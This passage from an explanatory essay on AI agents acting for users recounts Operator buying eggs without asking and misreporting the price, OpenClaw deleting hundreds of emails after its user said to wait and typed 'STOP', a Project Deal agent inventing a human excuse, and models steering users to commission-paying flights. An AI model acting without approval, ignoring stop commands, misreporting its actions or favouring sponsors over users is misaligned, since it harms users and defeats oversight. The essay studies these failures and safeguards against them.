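The retriever could miss an important message, and a grieving family would have to weigh conflicting quotations. It could also reveal an affair or a loss of faith that the patient had kept secret, as well as private remarks by the people she wrote to. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

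### Correcting the prediction in advance

Dana's father can't correct a prediction while he is in a coma, but he could have corrected one before his stroke. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that P4 fill in a draft advance directive while the person is still competent. The person could then approve or edit each answer, with relatives present if they wish.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes workshops where participants tried something similar with an agent for advance care planning. They set out their values and made their own decisions in resuscitation scenarios. They then saw the agent's recommendations and recorded whether they agreed, why, and what the agent should correct. It makes sense for people to decide first, because a plausible recommendation might otherwise influence them.

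A review like this can turn a prediction into the patient's own decision. If Dana's father reads "no resuscitation in advanced dementia", thinks about it and signs, his doctors have his decision and no longer need to rely on the model's accuracy. If he disagrees, his correction should override the prediction, and his reason may help predict what he would want in scenarios he wasn't shown. If he skims 40 answers and approves them all, the document looks like his considered decision but is still mostly a prediction.

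The choice of scenarios matters too, because a model that correctly predicts what her father would want in a coma may still be wrong about dementia. Dana could separately guess her father's answers, and he could start with the scenarios where her guess and the model's prediction differ. He would also need to repeat the review from time to time, since his preferences may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites research in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

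He could also limit how P4 works or refuse it. Earp and colleagues want people to decide which data it may use, for example by excluding posts more than ten years old, and whether its predictions should count for more or less than a relative's judgment. For patients who never considered the question, they list options including asking a relative for consent, using only public information and not building a P4 at all, but they don't choose between them. Doctors would have to be able to find a refusal as easily as an advance directive, or they might miss it.

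### Helping people state their choices

Funer and Hempeler want at least as much effort to go into helping people make these decisions themselves, with digital tools for advance care planning. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin suggests giving people very strong incentives to complete an advance directive.

There is good evidence that programs can persuade more people to write a directive. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, across 11 randomized trials, such programs quadrupled the odds of completing one. If 20% of people would otherwise have written a directive, that would raise the share to 50%. Programs worked best when they included spoken information over several sessions.

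Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. A directive may be vague, out of date or missing when doctors need it. Funer and Hempeler take these failures as a reason to build planning tools that are easier to use and revise. The two approaches can be combined, with P4 drafting a directive and a planning tool helping the patient question it.

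Conversation can also change what a patient wants, which a prediction from old messages can't do. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions* reviews a randomized trial in which doctors discussed the likely outcomes of resuscitation with hospital patients. More of these patients chose not to be resuscitated, and they felt less uncertain about their decision. The trial measured this within 24 hours, so some may have changed their minds later.

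## Two failures of user approval: Operator's grocery order and OpenClaw's deleted inbox

A patient can read a draft directive before signing it, and it has no effect until signed. Similarly, assistants that shop or manage email often prepare an action and wait for the user to confirm it. But in February 2025, Operator bought groceries without asking, and a year later OpenClaw deleted email after its user had told it to wait.

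### A dozen eggs

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 for US subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Operator had its own web browser and used screenshots of each page to click, scroll and type as a person would. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried it for a week and described the results in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025).

Fowler asked Operator to look for the lowest price on a dozen eggs with home delivery, and gave it his address. He also logged in to some grocery delivery services for it, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to another service, Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

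Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. It paid another $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the order to February 7.

Fowler had asked Operator only to search for eggs. Even if he had wanted to buy them, Operator should have stopped at the checkout. OpenAI had said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. Operator never asked, unlike the Electric Elves, which sometimes acted because a user hadn't answered in time.

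If Operator had asked Fowler before ordering, he would probably have kept his money, because any mention of buying would have told him that it had misunderstood. A question might not have helped someone who did want to buy eggs, because a confirmation written by the model can repeat its errors in reading the page. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees, so it could have asked for approval of the wrong amount. In another of Fowler's tests, it told him that an internet plan cost $13 a month when the page showed that the plan was $13 cheaper than his current one.

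Two other safeguards didn't help. OpenAI had trained Operator to hand the browser to the user when a site needed payment details, but with a saved card there were none to enter. Operator also had a "watch mode", which paused it on certain sensitive sites, such as email, if the user left the page or became inactive, but on Instacart it kept going after Fowler walked away.

### How often Operator asked

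OpenAI had tested these confirmations before the release. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a first test without safeguards, in which the model attempted 100 tasks like those the company expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

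OpenAI then tested the version with safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Its average recall, here the share of necessary confirmations it asked for, was 92%, so Operator skipped about one necessary confirmation in 12. If that rate applied to every purchase, someone who made ten purchases with Operator would have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of at least one going through without a confirmation. Failures like the one Fowler experienced were therefore to be expected from OpenAI's own figures, although the rate for purchases alone may have been higher or lower than the average.

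Most purchases without a confirmation would still have been what the user wanted. If errors and missing confirmations were unrelated, only about 1% of tasks (13% × 8%) would have had both. But they may well be related, because a model that reads "find" as "buy" could also take the request as permission to pay, which would make it less likely to ask for confirmation when it has misunderstood.

OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. That benefit depends on users noticing the mistake when they get a confirmation request.

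OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It had also begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and on detecting ambiguous requests that the model should ask about.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on the newer o3, and gave the new model extra training on when to ask for confirmation. In July, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent and announced that it would close the separate Operator site.

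The overall figures hardly changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% for the first version of Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version. OpenAI says flaws in the test make the 91.0% an underestimate. ChatGPT agent did much better on the most serious actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

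Fowler needed a perfect score on purchases, but how much such a score proves depends on the number of trials. After n trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or about 3% after 100 trials. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the tasks it shouldn't do at all, such as transferring money between accounts, while the two versions of Operator refused 92% and 98%. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warns that confirmations and watch mode don't eliminate all risks.

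### Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw, the assistant that people reach through messaging apps, on a Mac mini some distance from where she was using her phone. After it had sorted a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

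The agent began deleting Yue's mail. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it from February 23, 2026, and describes her screenshot of the conversation. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

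Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long session, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She wasn't sure this explanation was complete. Windows Central reports that someone on X suggested other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find from its files beforehand, but might have missed something.

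Both causes could have contributed. The software can reload files after compaction, so a leftover "be proactive" instruction in a file could survive, but an instruction that Yue had typed only in the conversation could not.

### How a summary loses an instruction

A language model remembers nothing of a session except the text it receives at each step. For an email assistant, this includes the user's messages, every email it has opened and the result of every command. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Compaction makes room when the window is nearly full:

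1. After each step, the software compares the length of the history with a limit.
2. When the history reaches the limit, the software asks a model to summarize the session.
3. The software removes the old history and puts the summary in its place.
4. The agent continues from the summary, usually without access to what the user originally wrote.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition in step 2 as

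ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window, and α is the fraction of the window that triggers compaction. Suppose L is 128,000, α is 0.8 and an average email takes up 500 tokens. Compaction then starts at about 102,000 tokens, or roughly 200 emails. A test inbox with 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens and never triggers it. Weeks of success with such an inbox would have given Yue no information about how the agent behaved after compaction.

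The summary prompt focuses on finishing the job. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work through compaction, uses a prompt that calls for a concise "handoff summary for another agent" covering progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and important data. For an inbox, the model might write, "Reviewed 200 emails. 140 are old newsletters and can go. Next: check the rest and clear them." This summary describes the work well, but it turns a suggestion into a plan to delete. In the formula a = π(i, o, m), the instruction i is now the model's paraphrase of what the user said.

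Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's case. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. After 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the session and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions.

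In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted email without approval in 30. The summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the restriction was missing (37%). The sessions weren't fully independent, since they combined 20 random starting points with five ways of telling the agent to continue. The difference is still large enough to make Yue's explanation very believable, though it can't confirm what happened on her computer.

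The problem also occurs outside email. When Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks, the summaries kept an average of 17% of them. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. In the tool-using sessions, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the instructions, and the share fell as the histories grew.

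Stronger models also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long coding and research tasks. In one set of tasks, the agents had to rebuild an existing program and were forbidden to copy it, use the internet or derive their version from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

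Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, task scores barely changed when the software compacted more often. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its own files to find out what it has built, but a rule that the user typed may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, an agent can list the emails in an inbox again, but none of them contains Yue's instruction to wait. The user sees steady progress and no sign that anything is missing.

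A fairly simple fix is to store restrictions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues added a program that extracts them from the conversation and attaches them to each summary. The program kept over 90% of the inserted instructions, and the models then chose the compliant answer to 93–96% of multiple-choice questions about what to do next. The design in *RECAP* keeps the original task prompt alongside the summary. This protects restrictions in the first message, but not necessarily those the user adds later.

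### Why typing "stop" failed

A typed message can stop an agent in two ways. The model can stop in response to the message, or the surrounding software can recognize the message as a command and end the run itself.

The model can respond only after the software adds the message to its context, which may not happen until a series of commands has finished. It must then prioritize the message over the task. Yue's screenshot doesn't show whether the model received her messages too late or received them in time but continued the task.

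OpenClaw could end a run when the user sent certain phrases, but Yue seems not to have used any of them. According to its release notes, version 2026.2.24-beta.1, which came out shortly after her posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases. It also added stop words in other languages and allowed punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!"

The software still required the phrase to be the whole message, so Yue's "Stop don't do anything" would probably fail even now. Looser matching could end a run whenever someone wrote "stop putting newsletters in my main folder", but a person watching an assistant delete their mail shouldn't need to remember an exact phrase. A stop button in the messaging app would avoid the problem if it sent the command straight to the software and not to the model.

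Shutting down the processes worked because they carried out the agent's commands. Without them, no further output from the model could take effect. But Yue had to reach the computer to shut them down, and doing so didn't restore the emails the agent had already deleted.

### Instructions, enforced checks and undoing

The two incidents show why it matters where a safeguard is implemented. An instruction works only if the model follows it. With an enforced check, the software around the model blocks an action until some condition is met. An undo option lets the user reverse the action later.

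| Safeguard | Operator's order | OpenClaw's deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Failed: OpenAI had trained Operator to ask, but it didn't | Failed: by Yue's account, compaction removed her instruction |
| Enforced check | A block on payments without approval would have prevented the order | Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented every deletion |
| Undoing | Cancelling might have worked before the eggs arrived | Yue could restore anything still in the trash folder |

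Preserving an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Operator had learned its rule in training, so compaction couldn't remove it, but Operator still sometimes failed to ask. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the restriction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

After the deletions, Yue's agent apologized, promised it wouldn't happen again, and saved a rule in its memory to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." A saved rule is better than an instruction in the chat because the software can reload saved notes after compaction. But it was still only an instruction, and the agent's promise didn't make it any stronger.

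Enforced checks are more dependable because they don't rely on the model's memory or judgment. The simplest check for Yue would have been to let the agent read mail but not delete it, since it only needed to read mail to make suggestions. She could then have approved a list of emails, and the software could have allowed deletions only from that list. The restriction would have to apply to the mail account itself, because Yue's agent worked by running commands on her computer, and a filter that blocked one delete command might have left it another way to delete mail.

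Purchases are harder to block inside a browser because the click that places an order is much like any other click, so the software has to recognize every shop's checkout page. It is easier to control the payment. If Fowler had removed his saved cards, or used one that needed his approval for each charge, Operator couldn't have completed the order alone.

Letting users undo actions avoids interrupting them beforehand. Scerri and colleagues suggested it for Electric Elves, and it would have corrected eight of the 13 errors in OpenAI's first test. It wouldn't have helped with the email sent to the wrong person. The misdated medication reminder is easy to correct, but only if the user notices before missing a dose.

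Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card company. Operator's own report appeared in a browser window he wasn't watching and gave the wrong price. To undo an assistant's action, a user needs prompt, accurate notice of it, preferably from a source other than the assistant. Getting a refund for delivered eggs also depends on the seller, the card company and the law.

### Do people read what they approve?

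Fowler and Yue would both have said no if their assistants had asked. But an assistant that asks before every action can teach its user to say yes automatically.

The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, so it covers coding rather than shopping or email. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an individual action. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of the actions were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

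Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one of the permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total to 943.

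These results favor a product that Anthropic was making its default. The testers were also working on a practice project, and people may be more careful with their own files. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison also favors auto mode, but it isn't a controlled experiment, since different people choose different settings for different work.

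Auto mode is an enforced check, but the software blocks an action only if the checking model flags it as dangerous. It might have stopped a mass deletion like Yue's because it was destructive. It would be less likely to stop a small deletion that was wrong only because Yue had asked the agent to wait, particularly if the checking model's only record of her request was the same faulty summary. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, though its published tests cover only Claude Code.

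Many programmers had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In earlier Anthropic data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users let the assistant work without manual approval more often than new users did. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in later can work for code, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version. It would have been little use to Fowler, who was away from his screen, or to Yue, whose interruptions had no effect.

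People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe something the user cares about. But a user may reject a plan only because they wanted a different feature, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people spot dangerous plans.

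The study of everyday tasks by He and colleagues, which included booking flights and paying a credit card bill, gives reason for doubt. Three of its six tasks began with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. The researchers counted trust as accurate if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Across the study's four groups, trust was accurate 75–97% of the time for tasks that began with a correct plan, but only 3–27% for those that began with a flawed one. Participants trusted most plans, whatever their quality. One said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

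Approving each step helped more, but most attempts to plan a trip to Japan still failed. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got only 3–6% of trips right when it carried out the plan alone, compared with 22–23% when participants checked every step. Letting participants edit a plan could also make results worse. When the agent set alarms alone from its own correct plan, it succeeded 95% of the time, but this fell to 75% when participants could edit the plan first. The agent used GPT-3.5, which made far more mistakes than today's models. A newer model would probably fail less often, but its plans would look at least as convincing.

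People may also not realize that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) first studied 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that they were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. The researchers then recorded the gaze, physiological signals and behavior of 36 people as they dealt with agent output that was correct, visibly failing or subtly wrong. Recording gaze and physiological signals makes sense if people can't report their own lapses.

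User involvement can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study in which agents performed better when they worked with a user, whether simulated or real. But an assistant has to use the person's attention sparingly. For Yue's inbox, 140 separate requests to delete an email would have encouraged the habit that Anthropic measured. A single list, with senders and subjects taken directly from the mailbox, would have let her judge the proposed deletions. The software could also have put the most likely mistakes at the top, such as mail from people she had recently answered, and deleted nothing until she approved the list.

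## Project Deal: agents that bought and sold for 69 people

Unlike Fowler and Yue, who expected their assistants to ask before acting, 69 Anthropic employees agreed in December 2025 to let theirs trade without asking. For a week, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold the employees' belongings in an online market, and afterward the employees met to hand over the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment and says the company doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

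Claude interviewed each person once, for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other message. The agent had no other information about its user. Each person had $100 to spend. The market ran on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, where software picked agents at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language, and their users couldn't intervene.

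Ten minutes wasn't enough to cover everything that mattered. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent's record of his preferences didn't include his possessions. In the terms used for Dana's bookings, this was a missing exception, because he liked that snowboard but wouldn't want a second one. Myers and Yorke-Smith's common-sense test, which flags a second laptop ordered a day after the first, wouldn't have helped, because the agent had no record of the first snowboard. The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking him before buying.

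Agents also made things up. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent explained a slow reply by claiming it had just moved into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had started playing a human. The claim did no harm here because only the colleague's agent received it.

### Four copies of the market

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same interview answers. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based only on the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets. They didn't find out which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had finished a survey.

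Random assignment makes the comparison between models much more believable. If people had chosen their own models, those who picked Opus might also have had better things to sell. Here, the same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another, with the same belongings and instructions.

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. To find out what a stronger model was worth, Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across all four markets, using a regression that amounts to

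price = item + market + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

S is 1 if the seller had Opus and 0 if the seller had Haiku, and B is the same for the buyer. The item term accounts for the item's usual price, and the market term accounts for general differences between the markets. Suppose Dana is selling a lamp that would go for $20 if she and the buyer both had Haiku. She gets $22.68 if only she has Opus, $17.55 if only the buyer has it, and $20.23 if both have it, because the two advantages nearly cancel out.

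The average price was $20.05, so buyers and sellers with the weaker model lost about 12–13% per item. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but not the deals. If Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate how much better they were at bargaining. The plain averages are also less tidy than the regression. The blogger dgallitelli, who summarizes Anthropic's technical appendix, gives these average prices:

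| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Opus seller | $24.18 | $18.63 |
| Haiku seller | $19.69 | $18.84 |

Opus sellers did much better than Haiku sellers when the buyer was Haiku, but slightly worse when the buyer was Opus. Perhaps a stronger model gains mainly when it sells to a weaker one, or the groups may have traded different things. Each average covers only 52 to 115 deals, so it's hard to tell.

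### Instructions to bargain hard

About 41% of participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively, according to dgallitelli. This instruction didn't significantly affect whether their items sold or what they paid as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could easily be due to chance.

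The agents seem to have followed instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it stayed in character throughout the negotiation for the folding bike. A user who checked the messages would have seen the agent following instructions, but learned very little about whether it was getting a good price. Anthropic notes that other research has found that users' prompts do affect how well their agents perform, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

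### Did people notice the weaker agent?

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. In the survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results.

A sign test calculates how easily luck could produce such a split. If the model made no difference to people's rankings, each person would be equally likely to prefer either set of results, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11, in either direction, is

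p = 2 × [C(28, 17) + C(28, 18) + … + C(28, 28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.345

C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 28. A split this uneven would happen about a third of the time by chance, so it isn't good evidence that people preferred the Opus results.

This result isn't good evidence against a preference for the stronger model's results, either. With 28 people, the split would have to be at least 20 to 8 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. If the true share who prefer the stronger model's results were 61%, as in this sample, a study of 28 people would pass that threshold only about one time in six. A study would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of passing it. The data fit a true share anywhere from about 41%, which would mean that most people prefer the weaker model's results, to about 78%.

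The fairness ratings support Anthropic's claim better. Participants rated deals from 1 to 7, where either extreme meant that one side had got a raw deal. The averages were 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, close to the midpoint of 4. But a 1 and a 7 also average 4, so these averages don't prove that each deal seemed fair. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

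Participants' rankings of the results also don't show whether they noticed a bad agent. Someone might rank a Haiku market first because it got them a bike, even if they overpaid by a few dollars. I would be surprised if many people could spot a $2.45 difference on a used item, which has no standard price. An ordinary user would be even less likely to notice than these participants, because they would see only one outcome.

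The participants weren't typical users either. They were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so $2.68 and $2.45 measure the gap between two particular models from late 2025. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such an agent, which suggests people can be happy with a service without knowing how good a deal it got them.

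### How agents choose between similar products

Most of the goods in Project Deal were one of a kind. In an ordinary online store, an agent has to choose among similar products, and things that don't matter to the user can affect its choice.

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock store to measure this for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick one for a typical shopper. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then estimated how much each feature changed a product's odds, meaning the chance that the agent picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't:

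new odds = old odds × exp(β × Δz)

Δz is the change in the feature, and β is how heavily the model weighs it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the store's "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1/9, or 0.11. The badge multiplies those odds by about 2.9, to 0.32, which is a 24% chance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raised the chance from 10% to 43%. A "Sponsored" badge lowered a 10% chance to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model.

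A product's position on a shuffled page is unrelated to its quality, whereas an endorsement might reflect it. Yet if a product moved from the bottom row to the top, its seller could raise the price by 113% and Claude Sonnet 4 would buy it just as often. The figure was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Newer models did better when one product was clearly best. In one test, the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o, the model behind the first version of Operator, failed to choose the higher-rated product 72% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed 15% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. But on a later poster, Besbes and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro still favored endorsed products and avoided sponsored ones, and that a product's position affected each model's choices differently.

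An update to the model can change what an agent buys even if nothing else changes. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the office lamp and toilet paper that the agent chose most often both changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. A slight bias against the top row became a clear preference for it. If this happened to Dana's assistant, she couldn't find the cause by rereading her notes, because the change would be in π, not in m.

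It helps if Dana tells the assistant what she cares about, but she can't rely on an instruction to remove a bias. An instruction to ignore position had no significant effect on the position bias of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced Gemini's. Adding an instruction to prioritize price made the models far more sensitive to price and nearly eliminated the advantage of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained.

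Later studies suggest that position matters much less for some models than for others. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, on average, but an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favored the first by about 26 points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price to price-sensitive models, but more than 80% to two small models that mostly ignored price. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low ranking deterred them less. Position affected their final choices mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that the user may not control or even see.

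Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to influence agents. Besbes and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three-quarters of cases this made no significant difference, but in one case the product's share rose by 23.6 percentage points. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose software tools and found that adding a lot of praise to a description raised a tool's share by 43 to 44 percentage points with two small models. Claims that could be checked had no more effect than claims that couldn't.

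### Whose interests come first

The agents' mistakes described so far were unintentional, but the company that provides an assistant may also have a conflict of interest, because it may earn more from one purchase than from another. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the extent that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts the user's interests first. They compare this with the fiduciary duty of doctors and lawyers, which London and colleagues also want for assistants that help older people.

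Aguirre and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that is too loyal. A man accidentally schedules dinner with his wife and dinner with the UN secretary-general for the same evening, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They propose that a loyal assistant should give other people as much consideration as its user would, with some fixed ethical limits for users who would give them none.

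Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested models' loyalty with a choice much like Dana's. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, one nearly twice the price of the other. The system prompt suggested, but didn't require, that the model favor airlines that paid the company a commission, and only the expensive flight was on such an airline. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

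The agents in the mock store counted a "Sponsored" badge against a product, yet many models promoted a sponsored flight. The difference is probably due to where the sponsorship appeared. The badge was part of the information about a product, while the flight's sponsorship was in the system prompt, which comes from the company the model is working for.

Information about the user can make the conflict worse. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A note about Dana's job, which she would have no reason to delete, could therefore cost her money. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that compare prices with a user's learned preferences and willingness to pay. This helps Dana if her assistant rules out flights she can't afford, but a seller with the same record could work out how much to charge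 her.

The provider also decides which model each user gets. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyzes this decision for companies that offer both a plan with ads and a paid plan without them. A more capable model can match ads to users better, but improving the plan with ads makes people less willing to pay for the one without. A provider may therefore have a financial reason to give a weaker model to users who don't pay. In a market like Project Deal, those users would then get worse prices as well as ads.

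### What a user would need to see

People are bad at spotting a conflict of interest from the conversation alone. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book. When a search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of that group reported any bias.

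This is much stronger evidence than Project Deal that people can miss what an agent is doing, because the researchers asked about it directly and had about 400 people in each group. It doesn't show that the steering hurt anyone, since the sponsored books were a random fifth of the total and should be no worse than the rest. After learning which books were sponsored, most people who had turned down a $1 bonus to keep their book still kept it.

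Labels helped little. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance. Aguirre and colleagues had predicted that disclosure alone would fail because companies would either bury it in terms nobody reads or repeat it until people ignored it. They also want users or auditors to be able to see what goals a system is pursuing. Sally Hubbard of the Open Markets Institute asks for less in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, arguing that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when they don't.

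For a single booking, Dana would benefit most from seeing the options the assistant rejected. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that shows the user a shortlist from an agent that picks one product and asks the user only to approve it. If Dana sees only a $520 flight, she can decide whether it is worth the price, but she can't tell that a similar one cost $410. She could ask for a comparison table. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short prompt like this defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models, except for harmful sponsored products. The table would also have to include every suitable flight, and Wu and colleagues found that some models hid prices when the comparison was unfavorable to the sponsor.

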